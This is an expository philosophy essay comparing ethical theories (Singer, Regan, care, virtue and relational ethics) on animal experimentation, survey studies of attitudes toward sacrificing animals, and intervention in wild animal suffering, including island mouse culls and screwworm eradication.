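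In practice, Singer thought a utilitarian could make a good case for abolishing animal experiments immediately, because this would spare animals immense suffering, the lost benefits were uncertain, and scientists would have a powerful incentive to develop other methods. *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research* points out that it is usually impossible to say in advance how many people an experiment will help. But uncertainty does not always count against research, since an experiment with no obvious use may lead to an important drug decades later. Unlike Regan's, Singer's case for abolition therefore depends on how productive animal research is.

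### Four people and a dog

Regan's own theory allows some sacrifices. He imagines four normal adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. If all five stay aboard, they will all die. Regan thinks the humans may throw the dog overboard.

Regan's reason is that equal rights do not make all harms equal. It would be unfair to treat one person's migraine as seriously as another's death. He therefore adopts the worse-off principle. When we have to harm either a few individuals or many, and the few would suffer a much more serious harm than any of the many, we should spare the few. Zhang gives the example of rescuers who can reach only one of two mine shafts. One shaft holds a man who will die of a heart attack without immediate help, and the other holds fifty miners who are uncomfortable but can safely wait. The rescuers should go to the man first.

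To apply the principle to the lifeboat, Regan has to compare how much death harms a human and a dog. He thinks the harm depends on the number and variety of opportunities for satisfaction that death takes away, and that an ordinary human loses more of these than a dog does.

Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, argues that Regan abandons his own principles here and is right to do so. But Regan can reply that the dog has the same inherent value as the passengers and has less to lose. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a sprained wrist does not think the first patient is worth more. Regan also accepts that the verdict would be reversed if the dog had more to lose. The survivors might then have to save a healthy young dog before a man with a week to live.

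### A million dogs

Regan also holds that the number of dogs makes no difference. He thinks it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard if that were the only way to save the four people. He thinks we should compare the harm to one individual with the harm to another, and never add the harms together.

Suppose we can save either one person or 100 dogs. As before, the person would lose 500 units by dying and each dog would lose 50.

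| What we compare | If the person dies | If the dogs die |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 500 | 5,000 |
| Largest loss to any one individual | 500 | 50 |

A utilitarian would save the dogs because their total loss is larger, while Regan would save the person because no single dog would lose as much. If there were only five dogs, their total loss would be 250, less than the person's, and both would save the person. They disagree whenever there are more than ten dogs.

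Both ways of comparing harms can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. Zhang asks us to choose between causing one person 100 units of pain and causing a million people just under 100 units each. If we compare harms one to one, we should hurt the million. But if we add up every harm, we may have to kill someone to prevent a billion headaches. We could avoid both results by adding up only harms of roughly similar seriousness. We would then have to decide whether a dog's death is close enough in seriousness to a person's for many dogs' deaths to be added up against it. People who agree about the headaches could still disagree about this.

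### Who put the dog at risk?

It seems odd that a million dogs may drown to save four people, but scientists may not kill one dog to save thousands. Regan answered in The New York Review of Books that laboratory animals are not already in danger. Researchers force them to run "risks they would not otherwise run", and so treat them as resources. In the lifeboat, the dog faces the same danger as everyone else, and nobody has violated its rights to get it on board.

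Singer replied with the case of a new virus that kills both dogs and humans. Scientists can save some of the victims only by carrying out fatal experiments on others. The infected dogs are in as much danger as the infected people, and nobody put them in that danger. If the lifeboat passengers may throw out the dog, the scientists may surely experiment on an infected dog. Since Regan ignores numbers, he would also have to prefer experimenting on a million infected dogs to experimenting on one infected person. Singer concluded that in such cases Regan would permit far more animal experimentation than a utilitarian.

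Regan could point to another difference between the cases. The passengers need only the dog's space, and would be just as safe if it had never been on board. The scientists need the dog's body, so they use it as a resource even though they did not infect it. Regan could consistently forbid the experiment for this reason, but then every infected dog and human would die, including the dog that the scientists refused to use.

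Singer also cited the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who thought it strange to make our treatment of a dog depend on how it got into the boat. We pull drowning people out of the water without first asking whether they fell or somebody pushed them. That is right about rescuers, but it matters what the people making the choice have done themselves. A captain who drags a dog on board so that he can throw it out later cannot defend himself by saying the boat was full. Laboratories that breed dogs for fatal experiments are more like this captain than like the passengers.

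### Varner's attempt to reconcile Singer and Regan

In the 1990s, Gary Varner tried to show that Regan's worse-off principle could bring rights theorists and utilitarians closer together on research. Varner (1994), in *The Prospects for Consensus and Convergence in the Animal Rights Debate*, hoped to replace political confrontation with a real conversation. Haynes reports that Varner regarded most researchers as utilitarians about animals and rights theorists about humans. Their dispute with Singer was then largely about facts, such as how often experiments lead to important medical advances. The harder task was to find common ground with Regan. Zhang's account of Varner's argument goes roughly like this:

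1. When individuals' rights not to be harmed conflict, we should spare whoever would suffer the most serious harm, however many others suffer lesser ones.
2. Death is the greatest harm, because it destroys the capacity to form and satisfy desires.
3. A normal human loses more in this way than any other animal does.
4. So if killing animals in an experiment would save even one human life, we should carry out the experiment.
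5. Preference utilitarians favour an experiment when it leads to the greatest overall satisfaction of desires, which can also happen when animals die.
6. So rights theorists and preference utilitarians can both accept some medical research.

Premise 2 differs slightly from Regan's view. Zhang points out that for Regan, living well also involves taking satisfaction in getting what we want, and wanting things that are in our interests. Regan also thought that a life of intense and untreatable suffering could be worse than death. But he agreed that death is normally a greater harm to a human than to a dog, which is all Varner needs for his argument.

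The two theories would still disagree about many experiments. The worse-off principle would permit killing a million dogs to save one person, but preference utilitarianism would not. They would agree mainly when an experiment saved many people or killed few animals for each person it saved.

In *A Critical Assessment of Varner's Proposal for Consensus and Convergence*, Clune (1996) objects that Regan meant the worse-off principle only for exceptional situations like the lifeboat. Laboratories, by contrast, use animals every day as a matter of policy. Clune thinks that applying the principle to institutions would shift burdens onto less capable beings so that more capable ones could realise their potential. Both he and Regan reject this kind of perfectionism.

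Zhang rejects Clune's objection for several reasons. Regan's wording does not restrict the worse-off principle to rare cases, and conflicts between people's rights are common. The principle also does not always favour the more capable, since we should spare a dog agony before we spare a person a mild headache. Regan's complaint about perfectionism was about the idea that some individuals have more inherent value than others, not about the worse-off principle. Finally, bad consequences would not show that a principle is false.

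Zhang adds that animal experiments are exceptional, because most people never have to decide whether to perform one. This reply is weaker, since most people never sentence anyone to prison either, but we still want principles for judges that suit their daily work.

Clune's objection is better if "exceptional" does not mean rare. In *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm*, Abbate says that Regan restricted the worse-off principle to "prevention cases", in which everyone involved will be harmed even if we do nothing. A healthy laboratory dog will not be harmed if nobody experiments on it, so experimenting on it is not a prevention case, however common such experiments are.

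Zhang's own first criticism of Varner is similar. The worse-off principle is only one part of Regan's theory, which also includes a rule against transferring risks to individuals who have not voluntarily accepted them. This rule forbids the experiments that Varner wanted Regan to accept. Varner knew about the rule but thought it was false. Governments shift financial risks between farmers when they change price supports, and they shift the risk of death when they conscript soldiers. Most people think such policies can be justified.

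Zhang answers that farmers choose a job with known financial risks, and that it may be wrong to conscript people even for a just war. Conscripts may also be able to choose another kind of service or prison, while laboratory animals have no alternatives. These answers do not entirely defend the rule, since a farmer may have inherited the land and had little choice of work. Conscripts also belong to the country they defend and usually share in its safety, whereas a healthy mouse gains nothing from a drug for human heart disease. Varner's examples may show that we can sometimes impose risks on people as part of a fair system of sharing burdens, but animal research is not such a system.

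Zhang's second criticism is that any agreement would be accidental. Preference utilitarians care about the total satisfaction of desires, whereas someone applying the worse-off principle wants no individual to suffer a greater harm than anyone else has to. Zhang imagines an experiment that kills five animals and saves ten people. Both theories might support it at first. But if news of the animals' deaths upset enough of the public, the total satisfaction could fall and the utilitarian would have to oppose it. If the researchers then discovered that they could save six animals but no people, the utilitarian might support it again, while the worse-off principle would no longer apply because the harms would be equal.

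This shows that the agreement would be fragile, though it could still have value. Zhang's first criticism weakens Varner's argument more, because it suggests that Regan would not have agreed to the experiments even temporarily.

### Harming rats to save farm animals

The disagreement also arises when the experiments are meant to benefit other animals. Impossible Foods, an American maker of plant-based burgers, tested the ingredient heme on 188 rats. Abbate reports that the company blamed regulators' requirements and defended the tests as the less objectionable of two options, since its burgers could spare billions of farm animals. The campaign group PETA responded by advising vegans to buy from companies that never test on animals.

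A utilitarian who believed the company's predictions would approve of the tests, since 188 rats could not suffer nearly as much as the animals on even one large factory farm. Regan would object that the rats were in no danger until the company put them in a laboratory. Abbate accepts the foundations of Regan's theory but argues that the tests may have been permissible and even obligatory. On Abbate's account, our duty to treat individuals with respect is absolute, but our duty not to harm them can be overridden, and we also have a duty to help victims of injustice such as farm animals.

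Abbate argues that harming one individual for the sake of others need not be disrespectful. In Abbate's example, Mary, who has a severe cognitive disability, is about to pour away medicine that could save a hundred lives, and Sam can stop her only by tackling her. Mary was in no danger before and gains nothing from being tackled, but Sam is surely right to do it.

Mary's case shows that a rights theorist should not forbid every harm outside lifeboat cases. It gives less support to the rat tests, because the harm to Mary is minor and Sam does not use her for anything. He would prefer that she had stayed at home and left the medicine on the table, whereas the company needed the rats. If Sam had to feed Mary a possibly toxic substance to find out whether the medicine worked, far fewer people would think he was treating her with respect.

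### Care and character in the laboratory

People who defend animal research sometimes ask its opponents whether they would save their daughter or their dog. In her 1991 essay "Your Daughter or Your Dog?", Deborah Slicer argues that this question misrepresents research. It suggests that one dog's death will save one child, when many experiments are repetitive, trivial or unlikely to help anybody. She also criticises Singer and Regan for treating such conflicts too abstractly and leaving out particular relationships.

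A care ethicist can admit that she would save her daughter first. But, as Donovan said of people who love their dogs and eat pigs, owing more to one individual does not entitle us to harm another. A mother's love for her daughter does not explain why a dog should have less protection than someone else's child, so experimenting on the dog but not the child needs some other justification.

Laboratory animals also depend completely on the people who keep them. Engster holds that people who create such dependence take on a duty of care. *Is There a Need for a More Expansive Use of Ethics* gives the example of staff who look after rats with diabetes insipidus, a disease that makes them urinate so much that their bedding gets wet. The staff put plastic containers in the cages so that the rats have somewhere dry to sit. This is care in Noddings's sense, because it begins with noticing what a particular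 animal needs. But if the same staff kill the rats at the end of the study, a care ethicist has to decide whether kindness during the experiment is enough, and Donovan would say it is not.

In *Virtue ethics and laboratory animal research*, Walker (2020) thinks that debates about animal research have reached an impasse. Philosophers argue about whether experiments are ever justified, while scientists assume that they are and try to follow the "3Rs": replacing animals, reducing the number they use, and refining their methods to cause less suffering. Walker proposes considering the researchers' character and the animals' flourishing. In her book *Of Mice and Primates*, she discusses character, context and relationships, which she believes the traditional debate leaves out (UNC Bioethics, *Rebecca Walker publishes new book on virtue ethics and animal research*, 2025).

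*Virtue, Vice, and Voracious Science* uses this approach to reconsider the work of Harry Harlow, the American psychologist known for separating baby monkeys from their mothers. Even when such experiments are legal and informative, we can ask whether a compassionate scientist would have continued them after seeing how the babies reacted, which a review committee that approves a study in advance may never consider.

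Hursthouse condemned the painful experiments on cats because they produced insignificant knowledge. A vaccine that would save thousands of children is significant, so not every painful experiment is cruel by her definition. A virtue ethicist could therefore allow some experiments that Regan forbids, but expect the researchers to regret them and keep looking for alternatives. She could also condemn a scientist who no longer notices when the animals are in pain, even if the research proves useful.

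### Do people think animals may be sacrificed?

Nozick's suggestion that people have rights while animals have only interests sounds like common sense. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane et al., 2020) reports ten studies, with 4,662 participants, that tested whether people think this way.

In a study described in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, 918 people imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine. To develop it, the scientists would have to infect and kill ten healthy members of the same species. The species was humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs, depending on the group. Participants rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many individuals the vaccine would have to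 save to justify the killing, 65 per cent said that no number could justify killing ten humans. Only 25 per cent said this about pigs. Those who named a number gave an average of 201 for humans and 51 for pigs.

Another study asked people simply whether it was right to kill ten individuals to save a hundred:

| Killing ten | To save 100 | Share who thought it right |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 4.2% |
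| Humans | Humans | 51.4% |
| Pigs | Pigs | 80.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 83.8% |

The researchers also tested whether people would act on these judgements. They told 208 Oxford students that the university planned painful experiments on 50 young pigs, or on 50 human infants, to help thousands of others of the same species. The students could donate part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the project. They gave an average of 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs. Thirty-eight per cent wrote arguments for the campaign against experiments on infants, compared with 19 per cent for the pigs. The students learned only afterwards that no such experiments were planned.

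People were therefore much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but many still thought there was something wrong with it. A further study of 124 people used a statistical method to separate reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many. Participants were much less reluctant to harm animals than humans, but their wish to save the larger number was about equally strong for both. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give animals some protection against sacrifice, though it is weak.

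This conclusion fits the results better than Nozick's slogan does, but the reluctance need not reflect a belief in animal rights. In another study, people were slightly reluctant even to destroy ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred. Since nobody thinks a chair has rights, some of the reluctance to harm pigs may be a general dislike of causing damage.

The results also do not show that humans deserve stronger protection. Participants still favoured humans when the researchers described the animals as having greater mental abilities, or a greater capacity to suffer, than the humans. Caviola and colleagues attribute part of the difference to speciesism. Anyone who uses common opinion to defend animal research first has to show that this preference is more than prejudice.

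### Replacing animal tests

Governments have begun to make the conflict less common. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, starting with monoclonal antibodies. The agency aimed to make such tests the exception within three to five years, using computer models and lab-grown human cells. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, with dates for phasing out particular tests. Its long-term aim is to end the use of animals in science in all but exceptional circumstances.

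All four frameworks support replacing an animal test with another method that works equally well. For a utilitarian, the replacement brings the same benefit with less suffering, and for Regan, it means fewer violations of rights. It also spares compassionate researchers from having to hurt animals they would rather look after.

These views may not agree about what counts as a replacement. Suppose a laboratory stops experimenting on live mice and instead uses tissue from mice it has bred and painlessly killed. Persson, Rodriguez Perez and Louis-Maerten (2024), in *Killing in the name of 3R?*, argue that research rules largely neglect death as a harm, and that the 3Rs should not encourage this kind of substitution. The neglect matches a common attitude. In three studies with 472 participants, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, found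 that people judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it, but that this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was human. Regan would object to killing the mice for tissue. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* points out that a classical utilitarian also has a reason to object if the mice would have had good lives, though greater scientific progress could outweigh that reason.

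Utilitarians and Regan could also disagree about timing. If reliable alternatives are ten years away, a utilitarian may want to continue the most useful experiments until then, because patients would die without them. Regan wanted all harmful experiments to stop at once. Even after alternatives have replaced nearly every test, a new disease might appear that scientists could understand quickly only by infecting thirty healthy monkeys. The British strategy leaves room for such an exception. A utilitarian would want to know how many lives the experiment was likely to save, but Regan would oppose it regardless of the number.

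## Wild animals: helping, leaving alone and culling

Theories that agree about farmed animals can disagree about wild ones. A fox with mange may suffer as much as a dog that researchers have infected, but nobody gave the fox its disease. If suffering is bad wherever it occurs, we have a reason to treat the fox. But we may leave it alone if our main duty is to respect rights, since mites cannot violate anybody's rights.

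### The case for helping

Faria (2022), in *Moral Considerability*, extends equal consideration to wild animals, so that we have as much reason to relieve a fox's suffering as equal suffering in a human. We send doctors to earthquake victims although nobody caused the earthquake, so it would be odd to ignore the fox because its suffering has a natural cause. Other considerations, such as the burden of helping or the risk of making things worse, can still outweigh this reason.

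The philosopher Oscar Horta thinks nature contains much more suffering than most people suppose. In *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013), he points out that when a population is stable, only one offspring per parent survives on average. If a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her lifetime, about two of her young will live to replace her and her mate, and the rest will die first, many by starving or being eaten. Most animals reproduce roughly this way, so Horta concludes that the typical sentient animal's life contains far more suffering than well-being. He thinks we overlook this because we picture healthy adult mammals.

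The arithmetic shows that most animals die young, but not how much they suffer. Some of the frog's eggs will die before they can feel pain, and a tadpole may have some pleasant days before a newt eats it. Horta can justify feeding a starving deer without the claim about totals, but he needs it for his larger conclusion that nature is a permanent catastrophe and that we should be willing to alter food chains to end it. For example, we might give a whole population extra food together with contraceptives, so that it does not outgrow its food supply and starve again.

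MacClellan argues that sentiocentrists need not favour extensive intervention. Those who do usually think that only pleasure and pain matter, and that we must either bring about the best outcome or guarantee animals a certain level of welfare. A sentiocentrist could instead value animals' freedom, however their lives turn out, or hold that our duties are limited from the start.

### Negative and positive rights

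A negative right is a claim that others not do something to you, such as kill you, while a positive right is a claim that they provide something, such as food or rescue. Palmer (2015) observes in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* that Regan gives animals only negative rights and denies that we have a duty to stop predators. A lion that kills a gazelle does not violate the gazelle's rights, because lions cannot have duties. Regan therefore advised wildlife managers to let animals be and to protect them from human hunters.

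Palmer thinks a theory with only negative rights is incomplete, because it would let us walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond. A rights theorist can add a duty of rescue, but then has to explain why it covers the child and not a drowning fawn.

Positive rights remove this difficulty but require much more of us. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) report in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* that Cochrane regards health care as a right of all sentient animals, wherever they live. If gazelles also had a strong right to protection, we would have to keep lions away from them, and if lions had a right to food, we would have to feed them something else. Such a theory can require as much intervention as utilitarianism, although it would still forbid killing a few animals merely to benefit a larger number.

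Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that a health service for wild animals would have to trap them, control their food and movements, and train them out of risky behaviour. Dogs can flourish under such a scheme, but wild animals would lose their freedom.

### Sovereignty over wild places

Donaldson and Kymlicka think wild animals most need secure territory. They propose treating wild animal communities as sovereign, much as we treat foreign nations. Although lions prey on gazelles, both depend on the same savannah, and sovereignty would protect it from human settlement, mining and pollution.

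Sovereignty also limits interference meant to help. Japan is not entitled to take over countries where murder is far more common. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow us to distract a predator that is about to strike, to stop a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem, and to repair damage that people have caused. They oppose trying to end predation or food shortages, because they think this would mean confining each species separately and turning nature into a zoo.

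Horta answers that a society in which nearly everyone dies in infancy is a failed state. Invaders usually exploit the inhabitants, but that is no argument against helping them. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many animals in fast-breeding species have little chance of a flourishing life, but argue that saving them would take away the freedom of animals that do have one.

This is a good argument against cages, but not against measures that don't confine animals. A herd of deer with enough food and fewer fawns could still roam where it liked. To oppose such measures, Donaldson and Kymlicka have to argue that the herd's existing way of life is worth preserving even though it includes hunger.

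### Palmer on relations and past harms

Palmer agrees that all sentient animals count morally and that we should not harm them. But she thinks duties to help arise from particular relations, such as breeding an animal that depends on us or putting it in danger. We have no such relation with a deer in a snowdrift. We may dig it out, but we do nothing wrong if we don't.

Our relations to wild animals can also give us reasons to help them. *Palmer, Ch 8*, a set of lecture notes on her book, considers a pet cat that preys on wild birds. The owner lets the cat outside and benefits from it at the birds' expense, so she has a reason to help them that a passing stranger lacks. Climate change may create weaker duties of this kind to a great many animals. Palmer accepts that this could make her view demanding, since she never objected that helping wild animals asks too much of us.

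Palmer explains our duties to distant people by the economic and political ties between nearly all human societies. But suppose a man from an island that has had no contact with the rest of the world washes up on a beach, barely breathing. We ought to help him, and whether our societies have ever traded seems irrelevant. If his need is enough to give us that duty, Palmer has to explain why the deer's need is not. Faria rejects Palmer's relational grounds in *Relationality* (2023), a later chapter of the same book.

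Engster's version of care ethics leads to a similar view, but the reason to help the deer is sympathy rather than strict duty. Donovan asks us to listen to animals, and most wild animals run away from us, which may suggest that they want to be left alone. But a trapped fox that snarls at its rescuer is like the cat that fights the vet's needle, and Horta points out that such an animal would probably accept help if it understood.

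### Compassion and humility

A virtue ethicist can criticise someone who violates no duty. For example, a walker is callous if she could easily free a trapped deer but strolls past because she thinks it is none of her business. However, Hursthouse's "respectful love", which means leaving creatures to run their own lives, fits freeing one deer better than redesigning the forest.

Humility is a reason for caution when we don't know what our help will do, but it is a poor excuse for inaction when we do know. Someone who appeals to humility only when helping would be expensive is probably not humble. Virtue ethicists therefore have no general verdict on intervention. Their judgment depends on how well the people intervening understand the likely effects.

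### Culling introduced predators

House mice that people brought to remote islands eat seabirds alive and are driving some populations towards extinction, according to Texas A&M's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* (2025). Conservationists can poison the mice. Suppose an island has 20,000 mice, each of which would lose 5 units of welfare by being poisoned, and that the mice kill 2,000 chicks a year, each of which loses 10 units. The totals are:

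- Loss to the mice: 20,000 × 5 = 100,000
- Gain to the chicks: 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 a year

On these figures, the cull does more good than harm after five years, provided the mice do not return. But a utilitarian would also have to count the later generations of mice that the cull prevents, whose lives might have been good or bad, and the fish that the extra seabirds will eat. A utilitarian would give the birds' rarity no weight in itself.

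Regan also denied that belonging to a rare species gives an animal stronger rights. He would probably oppose the cull, because the mice violate nobody's rights by eating chicks and nothing threatens them except the poison people would use. This assumes that the mice are subjects-of-a-life. Regan was surest that mammals aged one or older are, and few wild mice live that long.

Palmer holds that we have a duty to help the birds because people brought the mice. She holds that we also have a duty not to harm the mice, so her verdict depends on whether a harmless method would work. Donaldson and Kymlicka allow us to repair damage that people have caused. They forbid killing animals for our benefit, but this does not settle whether we may kill mice for the birds' benefit.

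A virtue ethicist could accept a cull of the mice if nothing gentler would save the birds, but would think badly of anyone who chose a slow poison because it was cheap. Donovan's opposition to killing counts against any poison. If neither the birds nor the mice depend on people for care, Engster could allow a cull out of sympathy for the birds.

Gene drives, discussed in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), could bring these views closer together. They pass a genetic change to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half. If the change makes almost all the offspring one sex, the population eventually collapses without any mice being poisoned. This would avoid most of the suffering and Regan's main objection to the cull, though he would still object to harmful experiments on laboratory mice to develop the drive.

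The main factual question is whether the drive would stay on the island. Kaebnick and colleagues think nobody should use it if there is more than a negligible risk of wiping out the species worldwide. A sentiocentrist can agree, but only because of what might happen to sentient beings, such as owls that would go hungry without mice.

### Eradicating the New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae burrow into the living flesh and eat it, and the resulting infections can kill the host. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* reports that an infestation can kill a healthy steer in weeks.

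Governments cleared the fly from North America, and for a time from Central America, by releasing vast numbers of sterile males, because wild females that mate with them have no young. This method is probably too expensive for most of South America. Scientists have also bred a strain whose female larvae die unless they receive an antibiotic. Fertile males of this strain would pass the trait to their offspring, and a gene drive could spread it through many generations.

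The fly has returned to the United States. The first case dates from 3 June 2026, and the first 15 were all in domestic animals (Kite, 2026, *New World screwworm in Texas*). By 12 November there were 128 confirmed cases in three states (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response. Kaebnick and colleagues had already taken the fly's resurgence in Central America as a sign that only complete eradication might last.

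Most of the nineteen authors, who include Palmer, find the case for eradication compelling. The fly causes great suffering, and removing it earlier from North and Central America had no known substantial environmental effects. They do not endorse wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, although malaria causes far more human suffering, because we can attack the malaria parasite instead. The parasite is a single cell, so a sentiocentrist has no objection to destroying it.

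The frameworks support eradicating the screwworm to different degrees:

| Framework | Verdict | Factual premise |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Required, if the money could not do more good elsewhere | The animals saved will not mostly starve instead |
| Regan's negative rights | Permissible, but not owed to wild animals | Flies are not subjects-of-a-life |
| Strong positive rights | Required | Nothing less would protect the victims |
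| Donaldson and Kymlicka's sovereignty | Probably permissible | Wild animals can live much as before without the fly |
| Palmer's relational view | Permissible for wild animals, with a duty to protect livestock | People did not cause the wild animals' infections |
| Virtue ethics | Compassionate, if people proceed carefully | We understand the side effects well enough |
| Care ethics | A duty to dependent animals and a kindness to wild ones | Treatment cannot protect the animals in our care |

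The utilitarian premise is uncertain because screwworms may help keep deer numbers down. If every deer that escaped the fly starved the next winter, eradication would do deer little good. Kaebnick and colleagues cite research suggesting that the fly is not ecologically vital, but they acknowledge that its role is not well studied.

Flies may also feel, in which case Francione could not ignore them. Releasing sterile males only prevents births, whereas the newer strain kills female larvae. Even so, a utilitarian would have to value the larvae's lives very highly for them to outweigh the agony of the animals the larvae eat.

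In their Hastings Center essay, the four authors say that the suffering of domestic animals moved them most, and that we probably have weaker obligations to wild ones. This is close to Palmer's view, but an impartial utilitarian would count an infested deer's agony as much as an equally infested steer's. An abolitionist would also have trouble with this view, because most of the cattle saved from the fly will go to slaughter. The biologist Kevin Esvelt gives more weight to the animals themselves. In Upworthy Science's *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?*, he suggests that the earlier campaign may have been one of the greatest triumphs of animal well-being, and that we may have a duty to remove species like the fly from the wild.

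The Prindle Institute (2026) worries that we are seeking control over nature that we are poorly equipped to handle. The North American campaign removed the screwworm fly from a huge area without any known disaster, which partly answers this worry. As a further precaution, people could keep some screwworms in secure laboratories and release them if their absence did serious harm.

### Why present advice is closer than the principles

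Few interventions have a record like the screwworm campaign's. If we removed the wolves from a forest, deer might multiply, strip the vegetation and starve, and nobody can reliably predict what would happen to the birds and insects. In 1973, Singer gave our ignorance of ecology as a reason not to interfere. A utilitarian who thinks predation is terrible can therefore agree with Regan that we should leave wolves alone.

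Palmer points out that this agreement is temporary. Ignorance is not an objection in principle to intervention, and even now it doesn't rule out some small measures, such as contraception for fast-growing populations, vaccination against painful diseases, and killing animals that would otherwise soon die in agony. As ecologists learn more, utilitarians will have to support more interventions, while Regan's reasons for leaving predators alone won't change.

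For now, Horta recommends research, vaccinating animals, feeding them when they are starving and rescuing them from accidents, rather than intervening on a massive scale. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept such help when it leaves animals' ways of life intact, and Palmer permits it. They would still disagree about whether to fund research into ending predation.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also disagree with Horta about habitat. They want people to stop expanding into wild places immediately. Horta agrees that destroying a forest can harm the animals living there, but denies that the destruction is bad merely because fewer animals will exist afterwards. He thinks it may be better that future animals are never born if most of them would have had miserable lives. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that even if an animal would have been better off never existing, it does not follow that it is better off being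 killed by a bulldozer.
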